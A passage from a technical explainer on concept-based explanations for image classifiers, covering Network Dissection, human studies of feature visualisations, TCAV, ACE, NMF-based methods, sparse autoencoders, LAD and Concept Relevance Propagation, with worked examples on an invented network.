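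First, it collects the channel's activations at every position in every picture and sets a threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed. It then stretches each activation map to the size of the picture and keeps the area above the threshold, called the mask. Finally, it compares the masks with the labelled areas for each concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that masks and labels share, divided by the area that either of them covers, with both areas added up over the dataset:

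$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

Here $M_k$ is the mask for channel $k$ in a picture and $L_c$ is the area labelled with concept $c$. Suppose the dataset has three pictures, two with a hurdle and one with a gate, and that "vertical bar" produces the following masks (areas in pixels):

| Picture | Mask | Labelled area | Overlap | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
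| 1 | 30 | hurdle, 60 | 20 | 70 |
| 2 | 10 | hurdle, 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 3 | 20 | gate, 25 | 20 | 25 |

For "hurdle", the overlaps add up to 20 + 10 = 30. The third picture has no hurdle, so its whole mask of 20 pixels counts towards the union, which comes to 70 + 40 + 20 = 130. The IoU is 30 ÷ 130, or about 0.23. For "gate", the overlap is 20 and the union is 30 + 10 + 25 = 65, which gives about 0.31. Network Dissection would therefore name this channel "gate". It can't use the better name, "vertical bar", because nobody labelled vertical bars. Bau and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A channel that detects something absent from Broden will score badly even if its meaning is clear to a person.

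A channel counts as a detector if its best IoU is above 0.04. This threshold is low. When the mask and the labelled area are the same size, an overlap of just under 8% of each is enough to reach it. Still, high scores are impossible for some concepts. If a concept covers 5% of all the pixels and the masks cover 0.5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even when every mask falls inside the labelled area.

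Bau and colleagues also had people check the names. Raters looked at 15 pictures per unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of them. The test covered only units that people had been able to name. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the names from Network Dissection and 91% of the names written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, partly because Broden had too few words for simple colours and textures.

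Another of their experiments supports reading channels one at a time. They replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of those channels, chosen so that no information was lost. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. If the original channels were no more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures, the number should have stayed about the same.

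A good match does not show how the rest of the network uses the channel. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that Network Dissection does not test whether removing a unit would affect how the network handles the concept. In the invented network, the "person" channel would contribute nothing to "horse" even if it had a perfect IoU with the label "person".

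### Can people predict what a channel will respond to?

If pictures showing what activates a channel help someone understand it, that person should be able to predict how it responds to new pictures. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). In the main experiment, ten participants saw nine reference pictures that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with natural photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with natural photographs.

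A second experiment, with 23 participants, found the same advantage for natural photographs and no significant difference between experts and lay people. When participants saw only one strongly activating picture, accuracy fell to about 73% with a natural picture and 65% with a synthetic one. The drop matters because many publications show a single synthetic picture per channel. Natural test pictures are the right choice for explaining the network's predictions, even if they give natural references an unfair advantage, because natural pictures are what the network has to classify.

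The task was deliberately easy, since the new photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's range. Participants could also succeed by spotting a general resemblance, without knowing which part of a picture mattered. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a stricter test in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square over a different part. Each square was filled with the average colour of the pixels it hid. One square was placed to reduce the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy still activated the channel more.

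Each of the five versions of the test had 50 participants recruited online:

| Reference pictures | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Natural, mixed, or natural with all but one patch blurred | 66–67% |

Synthetic pictures helped by only about seven percentage points, no more than the alternatives did. Two simple rules that use no reference pictures reached 63%. One was to choose the copy that hid less of the main object, and the other to choose the copy whose square covered the plainer area. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores. However, the squares had a fixed size and may often have covered only part of the feature that mattered.

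Both experiments used GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the easier task with more than 1,900 people and 767 units from nine models, which had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. With natural references, people scored roughly 80% on every model, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. People scored higher with natural references than with synthetic ones wherever the study compared them.

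The same study then made the task slightly harder for two of the models. It kept the same reference pictures but took the new photographs from around the 99th percentile of the channel's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply with natural references and nearly to chance with synthetic ones. Some of this fall is expected, because the two photographs now differ less in how strongly they activate the channel. But it matters for explaining single predictions, since an ordinary picture will rarely be among the most extreme examples for any given channel. The nine pictures that most strongly activate a "person" channel may do little to explain why it responds moderately to something else.

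Even the scores on the easy task may overstate how well people understand what a channel detects. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) reran the task after replacing the strongly activating references with pictures from the middle of the channel's range, which should reveal almost nothing about what it detects. People still scored 60.0% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They could rule out the wrong answer by its resemblance to the weakly activating references. People had originally scored higher on ResNet-50 (83%) than on ViT-B/32 (80%), but the ViT-B/32 score is further above its baseline. Knowing what a channel ignores may be a kind of understanding too, but it is less than the original scores seem to show.

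Colin and colleagues therefore dropped the choice between two pictures. In their new tasks, people click where they think a feature responds in a new picture, or describe the feature in their own words. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features. Across six vision transformers, 377 participants gave about 13,400 usable answers. On a scale where 50 is chance, the clicks scored 86 for a model trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose models of similar size. Colin and colleagues scored the clicks against RISE heatmaps, so the results depend partly on that method's assumptions, although a second heatmap method produced broadly the same ranking.

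People judged their own understanding poorly. They were most confident when describing features of DINOv2, one of the general-purpose models, which had the lowest click score and the lowest agreement between descriptions. When the study compared averages for its six models, features confined to a small area were easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had looked for a similar pattern among individual units and found no reliable one. The question remains open because this study compared only six models and theirs used a different task.

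### Visualisations that have nothing to do with normal behaviour

People can also misunderstand a channel because its feature visualisation is wrong. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose feature visualisations show whatever the builder wants. In their first method, a small classifier inside the network distinguishes synthetic images from photographs and switches a unit between two behaviours accordingly. This works because the synthetic images look nothing like photographs, even in the early steps of visualisation, when they are mostly noise.

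Suppose unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. The classifier's output $E$ is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture, and $k$ is a very large number. The deceptive unit $A$ can then be written as

$$A = \max(0,\ D - kE) + \max(0,\ F - k(1-E))$$

For a photograph, $E = 1$. The first term is zero because $D - k$ is negative, so $A$ equals $F$ and the unit responds to feathers. For a synthetic picture, $E = 0$, so the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$. Activation maximisation therefore produces a picture of a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues manipulated the whole last layer of GoogLeNet in this way, and its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photo collection, fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the visualisations show the *Mona Lisa*.

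Their second method needs no classifier. Synthetic pictures usually activate a unit far more strongly than photographs do, so the researchers added units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the range that photographs produce. All 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualisations, with no change in accuracy. Both methods require the ability to alter the network, so they are a concern mainly for auditors, who may have to examine a model supplied by a company with something to hide.

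To find out whether ordinary networks have a similar problem, the researchers made visualisations for the output classes of an unaltered GoogLeNet. They compared the activations these produced in each layer with those produced by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. Similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, where a synthetic "cat" produced activations about as different from those of a cat photograph as a pizza photograph would. Similarity rose only in the last third.

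This is good evidence that a visualisation can produce a high activation through different processing in earlier layers than photographs do, though it does not show that the visualisation is useless. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a drawing of a cat also has different edges and textures from a photograph. The mismatch in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects, is harder to dismiss. The test covered one visualisation method and only the output units, so channels in the middle of the network may behave differently.

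Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit that applies however good the pictures are. Suppose someone knows which pictures activate a unit most and least, and that those activations are 10 and 0. A third picture could produce 9 or 1, and the two extremes don't determine which. For neural networks in general, no method of using this information is guaranteed to predict other activations better than always guessing the midpoint, 5. Like the impossibility theorem for heatmaps, this is a worst-case result, and the experiments with people show that extreme pictures often do carry some information about typical networks.

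The paper recommends using feature visualisations to suggest hypotheses, using other methods to confirm them, and always showing dataset photographs alongside the visualisations. It adds that the photographs are not a complete safeguard, because manipulating a network can also change which photographs activate a unit most.

Newer methods make much more realistic pictures. *DEXTER* (2025) generates them with a diffusion model and reports an average score of 0.94 on an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.37 for an early method. Realism may keep the pictures closer to what the network normally processes, but an image-quality score cannot establish that. The layer-by-layer comparison with photographs tests it more directly.

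## Choosing what counts as a concept

Explaining a prediction in terms of concepts requires first deciding what the concepts are. CRP takes the simplest option and treats each channel as one concept. This needs no extra training or labelled examples, and the user only has to pick a layer. It leaves none of the activation unexplained, because the channels make up the whole layer. A channel can also turn out to detect something nobody expected. However, channels and concepts may not match one to one.

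### When channels and concepts do not match

Suppose the invented network had two other channels, P and Q, in place of "horse body" and "vertical bar". P responds both to horse bodies and to vertical bars, while Q responds only to bars. If $h$ is the strength of the horse body and $b$ the strength of the bar, then

$$P = h + b, \qquad Q = b$$

With weights of 2 and −1 for "horse", the two channels add $2P - Q = 2h + b$ to the score. The original channels added the same amount, so any given picture would get the same score from both versions of the network.

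In the example picture, $h$ is 2 and $b$ is 1, so P is 3 and Q is 1. An explanation that treats channels as concepts would assign +6 to P and −1 to Q. One more unit of bar raises both P and Q by 1, which changes the score by 2 − 1 = +1, so bars count in favour of "horse". But because Q responds only to bars, a reader would conclude from its −1 that bars count against "horse".

Channel P has several meanings, so it is often called polysemantic, and the concept "vertical bar" is spread over several channels. Both can arise because training rewards correct labels, and a network can get the labels right without giving each concept its own channel. A layer may also have to represent more properties than it has channels. It can do this with few confusions if properties that rarely occur together share channels.

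Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, warn that using single units as concepts can be too simple for this reason. Channels are still better than an arbitrary choice, since Bau and colleagues found far fewer recognisable concepts after mixing the channels at random. One way to keep single units is to give each several labels. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) sorts a unit's activations into five ranges and labels each range separately, so a moderate response can get a different label from a strong one. This helps with P, but it can't show that bars also affect the score through another channel.

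### Directions learned from examples

A concept spread over several channels can be described as a direction, a list with one number per channel. In the example, one more unit of bar changes the activations of P and Q by (1, 1), and one more unit of horse body changes them by (1, 0).

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, learn a direction from pictures. To define "striped", a user collects pictures of striped things (about 30 can be enough) and a set of random pictures, and runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector (CAV), written $v_C$, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures. TCAV uses it to measure how the concept affects a class:

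$$s_C(x) = \nabla S_c(x) \cdot v_C, \qquad \text{TCAV}_C = \frac{|\{x \in X_c : s_C(x) > 0\}|}{|X_c|}$$

Here $\nabla S_c(x)$ lists the slopes of the class score with respect to each activation in the layer, and $X_c$ is a set of pictures of class $c$. The TCAV score is the share of those pictures in which a small step in the concept's direction raises the class score. It doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a concept that raises the class score only slightly in every picture gets the maximum TCAV score of 1.

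Even a random set of pictures produces a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and reject the concept unless its average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, this test rejected "dotted" as a concept for "zebra" despite its high score.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on four networks whose behaviour they could check. They trained these on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed whether a network relied on the image or the caption, and the TCAV scores followed the same pattern. On standard networks, they found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". TCAV can confirm a suspected link like this, but it can't find a concept that nobody thought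 to test. It also doesn't reconstruct the layer's activations from the chosen concepts, so it can't measure what those concepts leave out.

A subtler problem is that the user's choice of pictures can reverse the result for the same network and concept, as the invented network shows. The slopes of its "horse" score for P and Q are 2 and −1. If a user collects pictures with and without bars, and horses of varying strength appear equally in both sets, Q alone separates the sets. A classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between them then gives a CAV of (0, 1). The sensitivity is 2 × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1, and the TCAV score is 0. If neither set contains any horses, P also signals a bar, and the CAV becomes (0.71, 0.71). The sensitivity is now 2 × 0.71 − 0.71 = 0.71, and the TCAV score is 1.

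The cause is that the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, call these the decoding and encoding directions. Their paper argues that the decoding direction shows where a concept is present but not whether the network uses it, and that the encoding direction is the one to use for measuring a concept's effect. If $a$ is the list of activations and $z$ is the detector's output, a standard estimate of the encoding direction is

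$$\hat{s} = \frac{\text{cov}[a, z]}{\text{var}[z]}$$

With Q as the detector, this gives the correct answer, (1, 1), when horses and bars vary independently. But if bars mostly appear with horses, the first number rises above 1 and the "bar" direction also partly represents the horse.

### Clusters of picture segments

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced Automated Concept-based Explanations (ACE), a method that doesn't require the user to name concepts first. ACE takes 50 pictures of one class and segments each three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, so that some segments capture textures and others parts or whole objects. It resizes every segment to fit the network's input, fills the gaps with grey, and records the activations in a chosen layer. It then groups segments with similar activations into 25 clusters, each a candidate concept,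 and ranks the clusters by TCAV score.

ACE can find concepts that nobody was looking for. For the class "basketball", it ranked the players' jerseys as the most important concept, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training pictures and found a jersey in 48.

ACE also discards most of the segments it creates. Fifty pictures cut into 145 segments each give 7,250, but ACE keeps only the 40 nearest the centre of each cluster, which is at most 1,000, or about 14%. It then drops clusters that are too small or come from too few pictures. This makes the remaining concepts look tidy, but a shortcut that appears in only a few pictures could be lost. ACE doesn't measure how much the discarded segments mattered to the prediction.

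The clusters may also differ from the categories people would use. Ghorbani and colleagues found separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny ocean, and couldn't tell whether the network treated them differently or the clustering had split one concept into three.

### Splitting activations into factors

Clustering puts each segment in one group, but a patch of a picture may contain several concepts. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) instead describes each patch as a sum of concepts in different amounts. It arranges the activations in a matrix $A$, with one row per patch and one column per channel, and looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

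$$A \approx UW^\top, \qquad U \ge 0,\ W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, expressed as a direction, and each row of $U$ states how much of every concept a patch contains. Suppose one patch shows the horse, another shows the hurdle, and a third shows a little of both. With P and Q as the columns of $A$, one exact solution is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

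The rows of the last matrix are the directions for horse body, (1, 0), and vertical bar, (1, 1). The third patch has activations of (2, 1), which is one unit of each. Multiplying each direction by the class weights, 2 and −1, gives 2 for the horse body and 1 for the bar. These are the weights of the original channels, so the factorisation has undone the mixing.

However, setting $U$ equal to $A$ and using (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the concepts also fits perfectly, but it just returns the mixed channels. A perfect fit therefore doesn't prove that the concepts are right. A fit can also be nearly perfect when a concept is missing. With only one factor, the best solution is a blend of horse and bar in the direction (1, 0.37), which leaves only about 8% of the squared activation unexplained but doesn't distinguish the horse from the bar.

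*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) uses factorisation in a method called ICE. ICE can turn concepts back into activations, so Zhang and colleagues passed the rebuilt activations through the rest of the network to see what changed. They tried between 5 and 50 concepts per class on two versions of ResNet-50. With more concepts, the predictions were generally closer to the original ones. Principal component analysis, which allows negative amounts, performed best, with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) close behind and clustering last. Zhang and colleagues still prefer NMF because people found its concepts easier to interpret. With 30 or more concepts, using the rebuilt activations for classification lowered accuracy by 2–5%.

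ICE usually works on the last convolutional layer, where the class score is a weighted sum of the activations. The unexplained part of the activation therefore adds a specific amount to the score, which can be reported alongside the concepts.

CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization; Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies NMF to crops of the pictures that the network assigned to a class. These include pictures the network misclassified, because the aim is to explain the network and not the human labels. Before factorising, CRAFT averages each crop's activations over all positions. For a new picture, it keeps $W$ fixed and finds the non-negative amounts that fit best. It also scores the concepts and maps them onto the picture.

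CRAFT's main innovation for defining concepts is recursion. Late layers tend to merge concepts that belong to the same class, because the network only has to separate the classes by the end. If a concept looks incoherent, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorises their activations from an earlier layer. A confusing concept for "parachute", for example, can be split into several clearer ones. The user doesn't have to rely on one layer, but still chooses which layers to use, how many factors to extract and which concepts to split.

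Fel and colleagues criticise ICE for treating grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. The method that Zhang and colleagues describe doesn't seem to do this. ICE's matrix has a row for each position, but no column records where that position is, so similar activations should get the same factor wherever they occur.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also describes activations as a sum of directions, but it usually has more features than the layer has channels, and it allows only a few of them to be active at once. This suits a layer that represents more concepts than it has channels. The standard version is a small network with two steps:

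$$u = \max(0,\ W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = Vu + b_d$$

The first step turns the activations $a$ into feature strengths $u$, and the second rebuilds the activations. Each column of $V$ is a feature's direction, normally with a length of 1. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

$$L = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j u_j$$

over the activations of many pictures, which need no labels. The first term penalises whatever the features leave unexplained. The second penalises active features, and the user sets its weight, $\lambda$. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

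Suppose an SAE for P and Q has features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It could rebuild the hurdle's activations, (1, 1), with one unit of each of the first two features, for a penalty of 2$\lambda$, or with 1.41 units of the third, for a penalty of 1.41$\lambda$. The second penalty is smaller, so training favours a single feature for bars. But because of the penalty, the loss at $\lambda$ = 0.2 is lowest with 1.31 units instead of 1.41, which leaves a little of the hurdle's activation unexplained. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active and more of the activation unexplained.

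*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) uses an SAE to find candidate concepts in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. It then rebuilds each picture's representation from a selection of named concepts, discards the rest and trains a new classifier on the result. This classifier's average accuracy on eleven datasets was 86.97%, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier trained on the full representation, so these tasks needed little of the discarded part. But the explanation applies to the new classifier, and an existing classifier could have relied on what was discarded.

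### Starting from words

ICE, CRAFT and SAEs all produce concepts without names. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) introduces Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), which starts with the names. For each class, a language model suggests 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for a cat. LAD then draws a small red circle at each position on a grid over the picture and uses CLIP to measure how well the marked picture matches each phrase.

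These measurements form a matrix $S$, which takes the place of $U$ in the factorisation. LAD keeps $S$ fixed and learns only the directions:

$$\min_{W \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - SW^\top \rVert^2$$

It finds the direction in the classifier's activations that best matches each phrase. To explain a new picture, it keeps these directions and fits the amount of each to the classifier's activations alone, without CLIP.

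Akash and colleagues tested LAD on 500 ImageNet classes with ResNet-34. One of their measures is higher when removing the top concepts damages the prediction more. LAD scored 0.902 on it, compared with 0.808 for CRAFT, 0.545 for ICE and 0.939 for FACE, a factorisation method that also trains its concepts to preserve the classifier's output. LAD's score fell to 0.507 when it learned the amounts instead of taking them from CLIP, so the phrases led to directions that mattered more to the classifier.

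It is less clear how much of the activation LAD explains. The predicted label stayed the same in almost every case, but the average squared error was 1.48 with 10 or 25 concepts, 1.54 with 50 and 1.38 with 100. Adding concepts did little to reduce the error. The paper doesn't compare these errors with the size of the activations, so they can't be converted into a percentage of the activation explained.

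LAD is also limited to what the language model suggests. It can find background concepts, such as "crowd in the background" for basketball, but a language model asked to describe horses would be unlikely to mention a source tag in the corner of the photo. The options compare as follows:

| Concepts | Data needed | Can they be unexpected? | Activation left unexplained | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
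| Single channels | None, except to name them | Yes | None | Layer |
| CAVs | Examples of each concept and random pictures | No | Not measured | Concepts, examples, layer |
| ACE clusters | Pictures of one class | Yes | Not measured | Layer, segment sizes, number of clusters |
| ICE and CRAFT factors | Pictures of one class | Yes | Measurable, smaller with more factors | Layers, number of factors |
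| SAE features | Many unlabelled pictures | Yes | Measurable, larger with a stronger penalty | Layer, number of features, sparsity |
| LAD concepts | Pictures of one class, a language model and CLIP | Only if the language model suggests them | Measurable | Layer, number of phrases |

### How much the concepts depend on the set-up

If a set of concepts belongs to the network, it should stay roughly the same under reasonable changes to the set-up. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* by changing the probe dataset, the labelled pictures used to define or name the concepts. They explained the same ResNet-18 scene classifier with two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal.

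First, they used Network Dissection to name 123 units with each dataset, and 60 of the units got very different names. One was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The name from one dataset usually scored below the method's threshold of 0.04 on the other, which makes it less likely that most of these units have two meanings.

Next, they learned CAVs for 32 concepts from each dataset and compared the directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, averaged only about 0.08. The classifiers behind the CAVs recognised their concepts well, so poor training doesn't explain the low similarity. In a layer with many channels, different directions can detect the same thing, so a low similarity doesn't prove that either CAV is wrong. But TCAV uses the direction to measure a concept's effect, and in the invented network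 a change of direction was enough to reverse the result.

A third method, which predicts the network's output from the labelled objects in a picture, explained "hockey arena" with grandstands, goals and ice rinks when ADE20k was the probe dataset, but with playthings and roads when it was Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. This is sensible, but researchers can often choose only from datasets that already have concept labels.

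Chance also affects the results. CAVs depend on which random pictures the user draws, so Kim and colleagues retrain them many times. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes a variant that averages the directions from several random samples. Averaging makes a CAV more repeatable, but it can't correct an error common to all the runs, such as grass in every picture of the concept. Clustering, NMF and SAEs also usually start from random values, and they can reach different solutions that fit about equally well, as the two exact factorisations of the same small matrix showed. A simple check is to run the method several times and trust the concepts that keep appearing.

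The choice of layer matters because different layers represent different things. Kim and colleagues found that CAV classifiers recognised colours well throughout the network, but recognised objects better in later layers. There is also no agreed number of concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues used 25 clusters for ACE, while *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on the same method, uses 10 by default and a different layer. Settings that work for one network can also work less well on another. Akash and colleagues found that, with 25 concepts, CRAFT's rebuilt activations led to the original label more than 99% of the time on three large networks, but only 84% on the much smaller MobileNetV3.

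### What a name can add

The name given to a concept often implies more than the evidence supports. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe ACE's concepts in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These names lead to different predictions. If the concept is "face", it should disappear when a person turns away from the camera.

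Names chosen in advance have a similar problem. Kim and colleagues learned a CAV from pictures of "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three showed pinstripes, probably because the CEOs wore suits and ties. A user who tested the influence of "CEO" on a class might be measuring the influence of formal clothes instead.

LAD's names can also be wrong even when its directions are important. Suppose the language model suggests "saddle" for the invented network, and CLIP gives the word a high score on the patch with the horse. LAD would assign the horse's activations, (2, 0), to "saddle". The fit could be perfect, and removing the concept would lower the score for "horse" by 2 × 2 = 4, even though the network has no saddle detector. The removal test is therefore evidence that the direction matters, but not that its name is right. Akash and colleagues show many examples of well-placed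 names, but report no experiment in which people checked them. Some of their examples also fail, such as "cold blooded", which highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile on a vision transformer, although cold-bloodedness isn't visible in a photograph.

A concept's name can also suggest an implausible order of reasoning. Explaining "bathroom" by "bathtub" assumes that the network recognises the bathtub first. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the features of a ResNet-18 and found that "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" were all harder to learn than "bathroom". The ResNet-18 was trained on ImageNet and was not the scene classifier, so this evidence is indirect, but it is a reason to doubt an explanation built from concepts that the scene classifier may barely be able to detect.

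Automatic naming can remove the concepts a developer most needs. Gong and colleagues tell their language model to give high scores only to concepts that are visible, help to tell the classes apart and are free of shortcuts such as background features. They then discard the concepts with low scores. This makes sense for building a better classifier, but in an explanation of the invented network it could delete "vertical bar" and hide the network's reliance on hurdles.

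## Scoring and locating concepts for one prediction

Explaining a prediction with concepts requires working out how much each concept contributed to the label in that particular picture, and where. CRP uses LRP to divide up the class score, passing relevance back through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution. CRAFT measures the effect of weakening concepts. ConEx, a newer method, multiplies a map of where a concept is present by a map of relevance.

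### CRP step by step

CRP runs LRP at least twice. The first run measures how much relevance reaches each channel, and each later run follows one channel's relevance down to the pixels. On the invented network, with "horse" as the label to explain, the steps are:

1. Run the picture forward through the network and store the activations. In the last layer, these are 2, 1, 4 and 1.
2. Choose the output to explain. The score for "horse" is 4, so "horse" starts with a relevance of 4 and every other class starts with 0.
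3. Pass the relevance back with LRP to the layer whose channels serve as concepts.
4. Add up each channel's relevance over all positions. "Horse body" gets 4, "vertical bar" 1, "person" 0 and "brown patch" −1.
5. Rank the channels by these totals.
6. Pick a channel, set the relevance of every other channel in its layer to zero, and pass the rest back to the pixels. The result is the channel's concept-conditional heatmap.

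Steps 2 and 6 are the same operation. Choosing a class sets the relevance of all the other classes to zero, and Achtibat and colleagues extend this from the output to hidden layers. Their formula is LRP's basic rule with a mask added:

$$R_{i \leftarrow (p,q,j)}(x\,|\,\theta \cup \theta_l) = \frac{z_{i(p,q,j)}}{z_{(p,q,j)}} \sum_{c\, \in\, \theta_l} \delta_{jc}\, R_{(p,q,j)}(x\,|\,\theta)$$

$x$ is the picture, and $(p,q,j)$ is the unit at position $(p,q)$ in channel $j$ of layer $l$. The left-hand side is the relevance that this unit sends to unit $i$ in the layer below. As in LRP, $z_{i(p,q,j)}$ is the amount that unit $i$ contributed to $z_{(p,q,j)}$, the total input of unit $(p,q,j)$. The set $\theta$ contains the conditions already applied higher up, such as the class "horse", and $\theta_l$ lists the channels to keep in layer $l$. $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if $j$ and $c$ are the same channel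 and 0 otherwise, so the sum is 1 for channels on the list and 0 for the rest. If a layer has no conditions, relevance passes through every channel.

A user can combine conditions. Two channels listed in the same layer act like "or", because relevance may pass through either. Conditions in different layers act like "and". For example, relevance for "dog" and "fur" must start at the "dog" output and pass through the "fur" channel.

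The invented network has the following concept-conditional heatmaps for "horse":

| Relevance passing through | Horse region | Hurdle region | Rider region | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "horse body" | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B, "vertical bar" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C, "person" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D, "brown patch" | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| All channels (ordinary heatmap) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The conditional maps split the horse region's 3 into 4 and −1, which makes the evidence against "horse" visible.

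The maps add up to the ordinary heatmap because LRP passes each channel's relevance down independently. They add up for any split by channel, provided that all the relevance passes through the chosen layer. In networks with connections that skip layers, some relevance can bypass that layer.

The maps add up correctly whatever concepts are used, so the sum is not evidence that the concepts are right. In the version of the network with mixed channels, P responds to both horse bodies and bars, and Q responds only to bars. P's map has 4 at the horse and 2 at the hurdle, and Q's map has −1 at the hurdle. Together with the map for "brown patch", they also add up to 3, 1 and 0. P's map at least shows that the channel covers two different things, which its total of 6 does not, but Q's map is still misleading about how bars affect the score.

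### Reading the totals and the maps

A concept's total relevance and the brightness of its map measure different things. In a picture of a dog, Achtibat and colleagues find that "fur" contributes more to the label than "eye", although the eye is brighter on the ordinary heatmap, because the relevance of fur is spread over the whole animal. If "fur" had a relevance of 10 over 1,000 pixels and "eye" had 2 over 20 pixels, each eye pixel would be ten times as bright as each fur pixel, even though fur had five times the total relevance.

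Adding up a conditional map over only part of the picture gives the concept's relevance in that part:

$$R_{\mathcal{I}}(x\,|\,\theta) = \sum_{i\,\in\,\mathcal{I}} R_i(x\,|\,\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is a set of pixels. A concept atlas applies this to the whole picture by dividing it into superpixels (small patches of similar pixels) and colouring each one according to the concept with the most relevance there. A pattern of dots on top marks the second-ranked concept. In the invented network, the atlas would colour the horse region for "horse body" and the hurdle for "vertical bar". "Brown patch" would not appear, because ranking relevance from highest to lowest puts evidence against the class at the bottom. Finding such evidence requires sorting from lowest to highest or by absolute value.

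A picture of a Northern Flicker, an American woodpecker with a spotted breast, shows what CRP adds on a real network. The ordinary heatmap mainly highlights the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show how much the head mattered compared with the feathers. CRP finds five highly relevant channels, which the researchers named after looking at reference images. They located two channels called "dots" on the bird's body, "red spot" and "black eyes" on the head, and a channel for stripes and elongated dots on the wings.

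According to the totals, the dotted texture contributed most to this prediction, even though the head dominates the heatmap. The atlas also shows a red stripe in the tail, where "red spot" ranks second. The "black eyes" channel is not specific to birds, since cats and dogs also have black eyes.

These results are more specific than the heatmap, but they still depend on how LRP divides the score. Painting out the dots and running the network again would test more directly how much they mattered. The ranking also depends on how the network distributes a property over its channels. With two channels for dots, each one's total covers only part of the dots' contribution, so a property with a single channel could rank above both while contributing less than the two combined.

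### Breaking a concept into simpler ones

CRP can also trace a concept back to the channels that it was built from in an earlier layer. The calculation starts from the relevance of one channel and adds up what each lower channel receives, over all positions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_{u,v}\sum_{p,q} R_{(u,v,i) \leftarrow (p,q,j)}$$

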